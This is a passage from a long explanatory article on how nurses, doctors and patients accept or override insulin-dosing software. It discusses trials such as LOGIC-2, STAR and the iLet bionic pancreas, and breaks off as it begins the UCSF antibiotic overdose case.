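| Average glucose, nurses alone | 109 | 123 | 150 |
| Average glucose, with software | 106 | 110 | 134 |
| Doses advised | 11,926 | 7,892 | 1,114 |
| Minor overrides | 155 (1.3%) | 66 (0.8%) | 19 (1.7%) |
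| Major overrides | 89 (0.7%) | 38 (0.5%) | 20 (1.8%) |

The software made the least difference in Leuven, where the nurses were already good at controlling glucose and the software was based on their practice. Amsterdam's nurses had the most to gain from the advice and rejected it most often. Hasselt's nurses also kept glucose above the target when they worked without the software, but they overrode it least, so being used to higher glucose levels doesn't by itself explain why nurses reject the advice.

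### Who decided which overrides were justified?

Nurses overrode 387 of 20,932 recommended doses, or 1.8%. Dubois and colleagues counted 240 of these overrides as minor, meaning that the nurse's rate differed from the recommended rate by more than 0.1 but less than 1 unit an hour. The other 147 were major, with a difference of at least 1 unit an hour. These labels don't measure how important the change was to the patient. The median patient in the software group received 32 units a day, or about 1.3 an hour, so a minor override could cut the dose by more than half.

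Dubois and colleagues classed 14 of the 147 major overrides as justified, including two that nurses had made to avoid hypoglycaemia. By that count, more than nine in ten were unjustified, but the paper doesn't explain who judged the overrides or what counted as justified. The trial's entry in the Dutch research register Onderzoek met mensen adds only that the major overrides would be "qualitatively assessed".

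The choice of standard could change the result. Suppose a nurse cuts the insulin drip from 3 units an hour to 1 because the patient's feeding has just stopped, and the next reading is 125 mg/dL. An assessor would call the override justified if the standard were whether she had a good reason, but not if it were whether glucose ended up between 80 and 110. She may also have been aiming for a higher glucose level than the software, as many hospitals do. Dubois and colleagues note that the American Diabetes Association recommended keeping glucose below 180 mg/dL, far above the limit in Leuven.

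In the researchers' earlier trial, LOGIC-1, which randomised 300 patients in Leuven in 2011, nurses made 25 major overrides. Van Herpe and colleagues described one as justified to avoid hypoglycaemia and explained the other 24 by circumstances unknown to the software, such as a disconnected insulin line or a change in feeding that nobody had entered. Those are good reasons to override the software, although sometimes correcting the entry would have been better. If the LOGIC-2 assessors used "justified" in the same narrow way, many of the remaining 133 overrides in that trial may also have been sensible. If they used it more broadly, most of those overrides were mistakes or matters of habit.

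Van Herpe and colleagues disclosed that three of them were inventors on related patents, and the same three co-wrote LOGIC-2. This is a good reason to publish the standard used to judge the nurses and, ideally, to have outsiders apply it without knowing what happened to the patient next, though it doesn't show that anyone judged the nurses unfairly.

Override counts and acceptance rates also miss periods when nurses did not use the software. In 80 of the 777 patients, nurses went more than eight hours, about the length of a shift, without using it. At one test every 2.3 hours, that comes to at least 280 doses for which they had no advice to accept or reject, nearly as many as the overrides. These gaps do not necessarily mean that nurses distrusted the program, since similar gaps occurred by accident in nine patients in LOGIC-1.

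### Why 98% acceptance can be good or bad

Dubois and colleagues take the high acceptance rate as evidence that the software, not the nurses' own dosing, produced the trial's results. This is reasonable, because the nurses changed fewer than 2% of doses, which can hardly explain a gap of 20 percentage points in time in range. But the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the nurses would have caught a dangerous dose.

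Nurses who check every dose carefully will accept nearly all of them if the software is nearly always right, and so will nurses who press "confirm" without looking. The terms from the break-even formula in the first section show how different these two situations can be. The numbers below are invented, except for the total of 20,932 doses, and a nurse who catches a wrong dose is assumed to replace it with a right one.

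| | Good software, careful nurses | Worse software, inattentive nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended doses that are wrong | 1.5% | 10% |
| Wrong doses that nurses catch | 90% | 10% |
| Right doses that nurses change | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Doses that nurses override | about 1.8% | about 1.9% |
| Wrong doses that reach patients | 31 | 1,884 |

Both columns give an acceptance rate of about 98%, but about 60 times as many wrong doses reach patients in the second.

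Only nine of the trial's glucose readings were below 40 mg/dL, which rules out the worst possibilities, but the readings can't show which column is closer to the truth. Patients in the software group still spent about a third of the time outside the target range, so many doses were less than ideal. Some of these were reasonable when the nurse confirmed them and became unsuitable only because the patient's condition changed. Like the large warfarin trial, LOGIC-2 had no group of patients who received every recommended dose without review. It also had no doses that the researchers knew to be wrong, so it couldn't measure how often nurses catch such doses.

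The override count may also leave out errors that nurses catch. If a nurse notices that someone has entered the wrong feeding rate and corrects it, the software calculates a new dose and she accepts it. The record shows an accepted dose, although her check may have prevented an overdose.

Overrides can matter even when they are rare. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred in seven patients in the software group and nine in the group without software. If the two overrides made to avoid hypoglycaemia each prevented a severe episode, the software group would also have had nine such patients without them. Two overrides in nearly 21,000 doses would then account for the whole difference between the groups, which was small and uncertain.

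### Space GlucoseControl: a warning that nobody entered

Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, found almost the same acceptance rate with a different system, Space GlucoseControl. They used it on 40 patients in Graz, Austria, and Zurich, Switzerland, with no comparison group. The system connects the insulin pump to the feeding pumps, so it detects changes in feeding without anyone typing them in. The nurse enters each glucose reading and confirms the advised rate, which the system then sets on the pump. Patients' glucose was between about 80 and 150 mg/dL 88% of the time.

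Nurses overrode 59 of 3,285 recommended doses, or 1.8%. They lowered the dose 54 times and raised it five times. The changes ranged from 0.1 to 18 units an hour. Some nurses switched off a drip when the system advised 0.6 units an hour, and some gave 5 units when it advised 15. Others felt uneasy about the rate.

How often staff accepted the system's recommendations was not a good guide to how much they trusted it. In a survey after the study, 21 of 33 nurses in Graz expressed complete trust in the system's reliability, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich. Yet the two hospitals did not differ significantly in how often staff overrode it. This may be partly because a dedicated study nurse ran the system in Zurich during the day, so the nurses who answered the survey may not have made most of the decisions there.

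The study's one case of severe hypoglycaemia followed an accepted dose. A patient who had been stable for three days had a glucose of 117 mg/dL, and the system advised continuing the drip at 6.4 units an hour and testing again after four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and tested after 90 minutes. The reading was 81, just inside the target range, but glucose was falling fast enough to drop below 70 within another half hour. The nurse did not enter the reading or change the rate, and the patient received about 16 more units before the scheduled test, which showed 38 mg/dL.

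Amrein and colleagues believe that the system would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if it had received the second reading. They mainly blame the four-hour interval and suggest that more training might have prevented the episode. The nurse looked for more evidence and found it but didn't act on it, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. The rate stayed the same because the system never received the reading and changing the rate required a further decision.

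### STAR in Liège: one dose in four overridden

Nurses do not always accept insulin software's recommendations at high rates. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* (Penning, Le Compte and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of another program, STAR, on nine patients in Liège, Belgium, for up to 24 hours each. STAR forecasts a range of likely glucose levels for every possible insulin rate and rejects any rate with more than a 5% chance of taking glucose below 90 mg/dL.

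Nurses overrode 23 of STAR's 91 recommendations, or 25%. The paper's figure of 12% comes from dividing by the 194 hours of treatment instead of the number of recommendations. Fourteen of the overrides involved just two patients, so the rate is a poor guide to the rate in a larger trial.

Penning and colleagues attribute the overrides partly to a lack of trust, especially as this version of STAR left longer gaps between tests than an earlier one. The nurses' choice of test times fits that explanation. When the program let them test after either two or three hours, they chose two hours in 11 of 16 cases, even though it meant more work.

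The paper lists every override. Nurses lowered the dose 15 times and raised it eight times. They lowered it in all 11 overrides where the program had advised 3.5 units an hour or more. They raised it in eight of the nine where it had advised 1.5 units or less, including five where it had advised no insulin. The nurses seem to have avoided both high rates and stopping the drip.

Nobody knows whether these changes helped. Penning and colleagues doubt it, because patients' glucose was less well controlled under the hospital's usual management in the 24 hours before the trial. But they did not compare the readings that followed accepted and overridden doses, and nine patients would have been too few for that comparison to show much.

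### Fear of low glucose

Nurses understandably fear giving too much insulin more than giving too little. As with mealtime insulin, a dose that is slightly too low is easy to correct later, but a sedated patient who gets too much may suffer brain damage or die before anyone notices.

In *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm* (Montanier, Bernard and colleagues, 2019), nurses at a French hospital rated their fear of hypoglycaemia at 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 10 and their fear of high glucose at 4.2. Doctors' ratings were lower, at 4.7 and 2.9. Fewer than half the nurses answered, and they worked with a written algorithm on ordinary wards, not with software in intensive care.

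Nurses may also give less insulin when they have no advice to override. In LOGIC-2, patients received a median of 27 units a day when nurses decided the dose alone and 32 when they used the software, although carbohydrate intake was the same. In LOGIC-1, where all the nurses were experienced in tight control, both groups received about the same amount of insulin. This suggests that experience can make nurses less cautious, though the hospital's target and training matter too. Fear of hypoglycaemia can't explain why nurses in Liège gave insulin when STAR advised none.

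Caution about insulin software is sometimes warranted. *Computer versus paper insulin protocol for managing hyperglycemia in three ICUs* (Peckham, 2015) compared 179 patients on the EndoTool program with 580 patients treated, mostly earlier, with a paper protocol at the same American hospital. EndoTool patients had lower and steadier glucose, but also more readings below 70 mg/dL (5.65 per 100 patient-days versus 3.43). Severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both groups. The software's target was 150 mg/dL and the paper protocol's was 140 to 180, so the lower target may explain part of the increase.

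Whether routinely giving less insulin harms patients is less clear. It keeps their glucose higher. In Amsterdam, patients' glucose averaged 150 mg/dL under nurses working alone, above the upper limit of 145. But trials disagree about whether tighter control saves lives, and in LOGIC-2 it made no difference to deaths. These studies therefore show that cautious overrides move patients away from the hospital's chosen target, but not that they do more harm than good.

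### Did departures from the advice cause hypoglycaemia?

Montanier and colleagues appear to offer direct evidence that overrides are dangerous. They followed 72 patients under an old paper protocol, which set the insulin rate from the latest glucose reading, and 66 under a new one that also used how fast glucose was changing. Nurses departed from the prescribed rate about 21% of the time under both protocols, roughly ten times as often as in LOGIC-2. The new protocol required more reading and calculation, and nurses complained about its complexity. Software does the calculation for them, so nurses in intensive care may accept its advice so often partly because it is easier to follow.

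Montanier and colleagues evidently mean that 60% of hypoglycaemic episodes followed a deviation from the algorithm. Their paper states that "deviation from the algorithm led to hypoglycaemia in 60% of the cases", which read literally would mean about 360 episodes. But the wards recorded no more than 213, and Montanier and colleagues write elsewhere that most episodes followed a deviation. Deviations seem to include tests at the wrong time, and nurses missed the testing schedule 57% of the time under the old protocol and 32% under the new one, so many episodes would follow a deviation by coincidence.

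For the more serious episodes, the paper reports departures from the prescribed insulin rate separately. Nurses had departed from the rate before 8% of the 23 serious episodes under the old protocol and 40% of the 15 under the new one. That is about 8 of 38 overall, or 21%, which matches the share of all doses that departed from the prescribed rate. Overall, then, serious episodes followed a departure no more often than chance would predict. The increase under the new protocol could be real, but it is based on about two episodes under the old protocol and six under the new one.

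Some departures in this study were also not deliberate, because Montanier and colleagues counted any failure to adjust the drip when the protocol required it. A busy nurse who left the rate unchanged while glucose fell would be counted the same way as one who chose a different dose.

### Few studies count overrides

Most studies of insulin software provide even less detail. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis* (Bhat, Zaman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies with 3,874 patients. None reported how often staff followed the full protocol. Three mentioned overrides or other departures from the advice, but gave no usable count. The closest figure to an adherence rate came from a study of EndoTool, in which staff tested glucose on time in 80.7% of cases with the software and 52.6% with a paper protocol.

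Patients with ketoacidosis need insulin to stop acids building up in their blood, even after their glucose has come down. The GlucoStabilizer program could recommend giving no insulin at that point, so one hospital instructed staff to override it and continue at 0.3 units an hour until the acidosis cleared. A count of overrides would not distinguish these, which corrected a known gap in the software, from overrides by nurses who disliked the advice.

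Bhat and colleagues found much less recorded hypoglycaemia with software than with conventional protocols, but rated the evidence as very uncertain. None of the studies was randomised, and differences in testing or record-keeping could explain part of the result. Without override counts, it is impossible to tell how much of any real reduction came from the software's doses and how much from staff correcting them.

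## Insulin at home: who may change the dose

At home, the patient or a parent usually reviews an insulin dose before it is given. Nobody else checks it, but the patient knows what they are about to eat and whether they will exercise afterwards. Manufacturers give this reviewer very different amounts of control. Most insulin pumps and calculator apps let users change the recommended dose. The iLet, an American pump, sets every dose, and users cannot change it. Other programs adjust a patient's regular doses over days or weeks, either with a doctor's approval for each change or within limits a doctor has set.

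Basal insulin is the background supply that the body needs even without food. A bolus is a single larger dose, given for a meal or to bring down high glucose. Many patients wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that takes a reading every few minutes. In this section, time in range means the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

### Users who can edit the dose

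Most people accept most bolus recommendations. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, Pinsker, Church and colleagues (2022) studied 25 people with type 1 diabetes who used the calculator built into the Omnipod 5 pump. For the first week, users typed in a fingerprick reading. The following week, the calculator imported the sensor reading and could add up to 30% to the dose if glucose was rising, or cancel the dose if glucose was falling.

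The median participant gave 89% of boluses exactly as the calculator recommended in the first week and 91% in the second. But in the first week, a quarter of participants changed the recommendation or bypassed the calculator for at least 29% of their boluses, while another quarter did so for 2% or less.

Acceptance hardly changed in the second week, even though the software now accounted for rising or falling glucose, a common reason to change a dose. Pinsker and colleagues cite reports that people who make this adjustment themselves often change the dose by much more than guidelines recommend. Readings below 70 mg/dL in the four hours after a bolus fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, which suggests that the new formula helped, although everyone used the two versions in the same order. The study did not compare glucose after edited and unedited boluses. With about 1,100 boluses a week, perhaps one or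 two hundred of them edited, it was too small to show much about rare harms.

Tack, Lancee and colleagues (2018), in *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, compared glucose after users accepted, lowered or raised the insulin doses suggested by a prototype phone app. Nineteen Dutch adults with type 1 diabetes used the app for up to six weeks. Of the 842 suggested doses that the researchers could match to an injection, users accepted 569 (68%), lowered 101 (12%) and raised 172 (20%). Glucose afterwards did not differ between these three sets of doses.

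This study had limited power to detect differences between changed and accepted doses. If glucose after meals varies with a standard deviation of 60 mg/dL, which is typical of type 1 diabetes, comparing 273 changed doses with 569 accepted ones would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 12 mg/dL. The study would be much less able to detect a difference in hypoglycaemia. If 5% of accepted doses led to a low reading, about 10% of changed doses would have to do so for the same chance of detecting the difference.

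Even these figures make the study look stronger than it is, because they treat every dose as independent and assume that a glucose reading followed each one. All the doses came from the same 19 people, whose individual totals ranged from 29 to 990 app entries. They logged an average of only about two glucose readings per person per day. Tack and colleagues say that the extra analyses allow only limited conclusions.

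Finding no difference is also consistent with useful edits. Suppose the app suggests 7 units for each of two dinners, and the user raises the second dose to 8 because that meal is richer than its carbohydrate count suggests. If the user is right, glucose ends up the same on both evenings. Edits made for no good reason should produce a difference, since one extra unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL in the worked example from the first section. The Dutch result therefore slightly supports the users' edits, provided that they typically changed the dose by about one unit. Tack and colleagues report the direction of the edits but not their size.

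The Dutch app users raised the dose in 172 of 273 overrides, whereas intensive care nurses in the Austrian and Swiss study of Space GlucoseControl lowered it in 54 of 59. Patients may fear low glucose less than nurses do, or the app's settings may have been too cautious. A nurse had set each user's ratios from a diary that covered only five days. If a user keeps raising the dose at the same meal, correcting the ratio is the better remedy.

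Users seem warier of calculators that adjust themselves. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two randomised trials of calculators that learn from a patient's earlier meals. The table compares these calculators' acceptance rates with those of the Omnipod and the Dutch app.

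| Calculator | Recommended doses given unchanged |
|---|---|
| Omnipod 5, typed glucose reading | 89% (median user) |
| Omnipod 5, sensor reading and trend | 91% (median user) |
| Dutch phone app | 68% |
| ABC4D, which adapts to the user | 78.7% |
| Non-adaptive calculator in the ABC4D trial | 93.5% |
| PEPPER, which adapts to the user | 87% (median user) |

In the ABC4D trial, 33 people provided data on both ABC4D and the comparison calculator, using each for 12 weeks. They accepted fewer of ABC4D's meal doses than the other calculator's, and cut them by larger amounts. Time in range during the day did not differ significantly. PEPPER users had a time in range of 62.5%, compared with 58.4% with an ordinary calculator, a difference that could be due to chance.

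Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that low acceptance may have limited ABC4D's benefit, but users may also have rejected the doses because they were worse. As with the insulin software in intensive care, we can't tell from the acceptance rate which explanation is right.

Override rates can also exaggerate how much users disagree with the software. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* reports a small test of software that detects a meal from glucose readings and proposes a bolus. Participants or investigators changed 54.5% of the proposed doses, far more than in any of the other studies, but the average change was only 0.35 units, and they lowered the dose just once.

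### How the iLet sets doses

The iLet takes the amount out of the user's hands altogether. Setting it up requires only the patient's body weight. According to Marks, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, the pump starts by assuming a need of 0.6 units per kilogram per day, or 42 units for someone who weighs 70 kg. It then adapts to the patient. The manufacturer's guide for clinicians, Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), describes three algorithms that run side by side:

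- The basal algorithm sets the background supply every five minutes from the current glucose level, its trend and the previous 24 hours. It can stop the supply completely when glucose is low or falling fast.
- The correction algorithm adds insulin, also every five minutes, when glucose is well above target or rising quickly. It subtracts the effect of insulin that is still active.
- The meal algorithm gives a bolus when the user announces breakfast, lunch or dinner as "Usual for me", "More" or "Less".

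The meal bolus is meant to supply about 75% of the insulin the meal will need, and the correction algorithm supplies the rest. "Less" gives half the usual bolus and "More" gives one and a half times as much. If a person's usual lunch bolus is 6 units, the only other choices are 3 and 9. The pump calculates a separate dose for each of the three meals from the total meal and correction insulin it delivered in the four hours after earlier announcements.

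The pump also has hard limits. Basal and correction insulin together cannot exceed 3 units in a five-minute step while the sensor is working, and a meal bolus cannot exceed 24 units. After a sensor reading below 60 mg/dL, the pump gives no correction insulin for an hour, so that sugar eaten to treat low blood glucose does not trigger another dose.

Users can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and a different one for sleep. They can't enter a carbohydrate ratio, type in a dose or give themselves a correction. If the sensor fails, they can enter a fingerprick reading, but the pump still calculates any insulin dose.

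This design prevents some of the typing errors described in the first section, but not errors of judgement. A user who presses "More" for an ordinary meal increases the bolus by half, as if they had entered 90 g of carbohydrate for a 60 g meal in a standard calculator. The iLet can compensate only partly, by cutting the basal supply afterwards.

### What the iLet trial compared

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports the main test of the pump. The trial randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres to use either the iLet or their usual treatment plus a continuous glucose monitor for 13 weeks. Beta Bionics supplied the pumps, and two of the authors were employees and shareholders. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

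| | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, start and end | 7.9%, 7.3% | 7.7%, 7.7% |
| Time in range, start and during the trial | 51%, 65% | 51%, 54% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (median) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (median) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 10 | 3 |
| The same, per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Unscheduled visits | 64 | 12 |

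After adjustment for differences at the start, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, and time in range was 11 percentage points higher, or about 2.6 more hours a day. Time below range did not differ. These gains are substantial, and people using the iLet no longer had to count carbohydrate or work out doses.

The trial is much less reassuring about severe hypoglycaemia, defined as an episode that impaired thinking and required another person's help. The rate was higher with the iLet, though the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39). But there were only 13 episodes in total, so by a simple calculation, the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from about half to six times the rate under usual care.

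The difference in unscheduled visits is hard to interpret because people in the iLet group were told to contact the trial staff about problems such as raised ketones, the acids that build up when insulin runs short, while those in the other group called their own doctors. The iLet group also had 214 episodes of high glucose recorded as adverse events, against 2 in the other group. The trial's medical monitor attributed nearly all of them to failures of the tube or needle that carries insulin into the body, and the protocol required staff to report such failures only for iLet users.

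Some later summaries make the evidence look broader than it is. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (Kumar, Aakash and colleagues, 2025) pools four publications from this one trial as if they were separate trials: the main report and its companion papers on adults, children and a faster-acting insulin. Because all four come from the same trial, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

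The trial shows that the iLet works better than the mix of treatments participants had been using. It can't show whether removing the ability to change doses helped, because no group used an iLet that allowed this. In the comparison group, only 30% used a pump that automatically raised and lowered insulin. Most of the others injected insulin or used a pump without automation, so the iLet's advantage may come largely from adjusting the dose every five minutes.

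Results from other pumps support that explanation. Nwokolo and Hovorka (2023), in *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, list trials in which automated systems raised time in range by about 9 to 15 percentage points while users kept control of their mealtime boluses. One of those systems, Control-IQ, raised it by 11 points, the same as the iLet. Nwokolo and Hovorka warn against ranking devices across trials with different participants and comparison groups, but the results still show that a pump can achieve a gain of this size without taking that control away from users.

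In the iLet trial, the HbA1c advantage grew from 0.5 to 0.6 points when Russell and colleagues left out people who had used an automated pump before the trial. The iLet therefore seems to have added less for people who already had automation and could edit their doses. This isn't a direct test of dose editing, because their old pumps differed from the iLet in many other ways.

Users also tell the pump about their meals, and two trials have isolated the effect of how much detail they give. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a randomised trial in adolescents who all used the MiniMed 780G pump. Those who chose from three fixed meal sizes had a time in range of 73.5%, nearly seven percentage points lower than the 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrate.

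A smaller trial found no such loss. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) describes 16 adolescents at a residential camp who used an open-source system for three days in each of three modes, in random order. They entered grams of carbohydrate in one mode, announced meals roughly in another and announced nothing in the third. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in every mode. Three-day periods with camp meals are weak evidence about a school year, and the trial was too small to detect modest differences. Both trials varied the information users gave the pump, but neither varied whether users could reject the dose it calculated.

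### Exercise, illness and false meal sizes

Users most miss being able to change the dose when they know something the pump can't yet detect. Exercise is the clearest example, because it usually makes insulin act more strongly, and a bolus given before a run can't be withdrawn once glucose starts to fall.

In the position statement *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* (Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2024), the European and international diabetes societies recommend that people raise the pump's target one to two hours before exercise they expect to lower their glucose. If they eat within two hours of exercising, they should also cut the meal bolus by 25 to 33%.

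An iLet user cannot properly follow either recommendation. The Omnipod 5 and MiniMed 780G have an exercise target of 150 mg/dL, and CamAPS FX allows a target of up to about 200, but the iLet's highest target is 130. The recommended cut would reduce a 6-unit lunch bolus to 4–4.5 units, but the iLet offers only 6 units, or 3 if the user announces the meal as "Less".

For exercise, Moser and colleagues suggest using the iLet's highest target, announcing a smaller meal, or suspending the pump for some activities. They also advise people who want a snack before exercise to disconnect the pump before eating. Otherwise the iLet may respond to the rise in glucose by giving the insulin the user was trying to avoid. These suggestions rest mainly on expert opinion and studies of other pumps, because nobody had formally tested the current iLet during exercise.

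Stopping the iLet insulin pump has become easier. Training slides from Texas Children's, a hospital in Houston, describe an iLet with no exercise mode and no way to suspend insulin, so users had to disconnect the pump to stop it. Beta Bionics' later *iLet Bionic Pancreas System Quick Reference Guide* includes a "Pause Insulin" function, which lets users stop the insulin but doesn't let them choose a slightly smaller dose.

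Illness often creates the opposite problem, because an infection can sharply increase the need for insulin. Someone with an ordinary pump can raise the doses when a fever starts. The iLet responds to glucose that is already high and, according to the manufacturer's guide, gradually doses more aggressively as the apparent need for insulin rises. This design keeps patients from overreacting but also prevents them from raising the dose early.

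Sometimes the most insulin that a pump's algorithms allow is not enough. In the iLet trial, two children had long periods of high glucose even though the pump was delivering its maximum. Their doctors also prescribed glargine, a long-acting insulin. This was an override made outside the pump, which has no record of such injections and can only respond to their effect on glucose.

A user can also try to control the dose by giving the pump false information. Someone with high glucose might announce a meal they do not intend to eat. The PANTHER Program's *iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a training sheet from the University of Colorado, tells users not to do this because it disrupts the pump's learning and makes low glucose more likely.

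Announcing a meal without eating can deliver too much insulin. According to the manufacturer's description of the algorithm, the pump calculates a meal bolus on the assumption that food will follow, without regard to the current glucose level. For a user with a glucose of 250 mg/dL and a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per unit, about 3 units would bring glucose down to 120 mg/dL. If that user announces a usual lunch but does not eat, the pump gives 6 units, possibly on top of corrections it has already delivered, with no carbohydrate to balance them.

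Understating a meal can lead to wrong doses later. Beta Bionics warns users with low glucose before a meal not to announce a smaller meal to get less insulin. Suppose a usual lunch needs 8 units in total, and the user announces it as "Less". The pump gives 3 units at once and then adds about 5 in corrections as glucose rises. It records that a small lunch needed 8 units, twice what one really needs, and may raise the bolus for the next lunch.

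This seems to contradict Moser and colleagues, who recommend the same false entry before exercise, but the effect on the pump's learning depends on whether the user then exercises. If exercise halves the need for insulin, the pump adds few corrections, and the four-hour total looks like that of a small meal. If the user cancels the exercise, the pump learns the wrong dose for a small meal. Either way, the pump can't distinguish a small lunch from a large lunch followed by exercise.

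Clinicians can also work around the restriction by using the pump's weight field to set the dose. Marks and colleagues describe using double-strength insulin in the iLet for people who need very large doses, a use that no regulator has approved and that the insulin's label advises against. They suggest resetting the pump and entering half the patient's weight, because each pump "unit" now contains two units of insulin. They also suggest choosing the weight to suit the patient's known daily dose. For someone who takes 120 ordinary units a day, the pump should start at 60 of its own units, which means entering 100 kg whatever the patient weighs.

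Warnings and workarounds in training material show that clinicians and the manufacturer expect people to try these things, but not how many do. In the iLet trial, participants announced an average of 3.0 meals a day, so false announcements can't have been very common unless people also left real meals unannounced. The trial report doesn't count false announcements, and volunteers in close contact with researchers may follow instructions better than other users. Data from ordinary use would be more informative, but *Closed-loop therapy*, a review from April 2025, found no published analyses of such data for the iLet.

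### Approving each change or setting limits once

For some patients, the main problem is that their regular insulin dose stays wrong for weeks because nobody adjusts it. Changing the dose step by step until glucose reaches its target is called titration. Software can calculate each change, but the patient may still have to wait for a doctor to approve it.

DreaMed Advisor Pro analyses data from an insulin pump and glucose monitor and proposes new pump settings to the patient's clinician. Nimri and colleagues compared it with dose adjustments by doctors for six months in people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports 108 participants, half in each group, while *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports 122. Both reviews report that the software kept glucose in range about as well as the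 doctors did, within the margin the researchers had set in advance. The software group had fewer severe adverse events.

That result supports using the software where specialists are scarce. Like the large warfarin trial, though, it doesn't show what a clinician's approval adds.

A Chinese trial shows the approval step more clearly, although it took place in hospital. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin doses set by a machine-learning system or by senior diabetes specialists. Doctors reviewed the software's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference that could be due to chance.

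Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but only 75 patients received the software's doses, so the true risk over five days could still be as high as about 4%. The doctors changed so few doses that the trial is close to a test of the software alone, like the Leicester trial of warfarin dosing in children. Their review can hardly have affected average glucose. It might have prevented rare, serious harm, but Ying and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the eight doses the doctors rejected.

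The choice of patients may also explain some of the agreement. The trial excluded people with acute complications of diabetes, severe infections or surgery during their stay, and did not study patients on steroids or tube feeding. Doctors are most likely to know something that a dosing model does not account for when they treat these patients, so 99% acceptance in stable patients is a poor guide to how often doctors should intervene on a general ward.

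Rodrigues and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Nayak and colleagues, who gave adults with type 2 diabetes a program that ran on an Amazon Alexa speaker. Patients told the program their morning glucose, and it told them how much long-acting insulin to take. It followed rules that clinicians had approved in advance, so they did not have to approve each dose change. If a patient had mild hypoglycaemia, the program lowered the dose without waiting for a doctor. In the comparison group, clinicians adjusted the doses as part of ordinary care.

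| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Median time to reach the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the glucose goal | 81.3% | 25.0% |
| Change in morning glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Took insulin as prescribed | 82.9% | 50.2% |

Neither the assistant's users nor the trial staff recorded any severe hypoglycaemia among those users, and both groups had a similar number of milder episodes. The trial was small and relied on self-reported glucose readings, so it could easily have missed an uncommon harm.

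Patients with the assistant had a dose change about every eight days, compared with every five weeks in ordinary care. For these patients, delay was probably a bigger danger than a slightly wrong dose. But the trial doesn't prove that requiring a clinician's approval caused the delay. Ordinary care was slow partly because patients saw or spoke to their clinicians infrequently, and a doctor who approved changes by phone every morning might have done just as well. The assistant also prompted patients to check their glucose and take their insulin, which would have helped them no matter who chose the dose.

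Rules approved in advance also protect against fewer problems than a doctor does by looking at each case. A doctor can notice that a patient sounds confused, or that a run of high readings began when another doctor prescribed steroids. The rules can limit the size of a change and respond to a reported low, but they can't account for confusion or a new prescription unless the program includes a question about it.

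None of these trials randomly assigned whether doses needed approval. Rodrigues and colleagues searched three databases up to July 2026 and included seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, none of which compared the same software with and without approval. Their review is not exhaustive, since it omits the trial by Nimri and colleagues, which didn't make this comparison either.

Jacobs and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of user confirmation when they compared two automated insulin systems that used a smartwatch to detect physical activity. One adjusted insulin continuously without user confirmation. The other required users to confirm that they were exercising, then reduced insulin by a preset amount. During a 12-hour session in the clinic, glucose was below range 1.3% of the time with the automatic system and 2.5% with the one that required confirmation, a difference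 that could easily be due to chance. Over the full 76 hours, glucose was in range 71.2% of the time with the automatic system and 75.5% with the other. The systems also used different dosing algorithms, so even a large difference would not have shown whether confirmation was responsible.

A proper test would give every patient the same software and the same limits, then randomly decide whose dose changes must wait for approval. A few hundred people would be enough to measure average glucose. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe hypoglycaemia from 10 to 15 episodes per 100 person-years would require following nearly 800 people in each group for a year. The iLet trial had about 57 person-years of follow-up in one group and 28 in the other.

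## A hospital overdose that passed every check

Trials with a few hundred patients seldom include a disastrous error, so some of the best evidence on how grossly wrong doses get past reviewers comes from accidents. In one well-documented case, in July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. A doctor, a pharmacist, a dispensing robot and a nurse with a barcode scanner had all handled the order.

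Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and made the case the centre of his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. He describes the overdose at length in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). Like many later accounts, he rounds the number of tablets up to 39.

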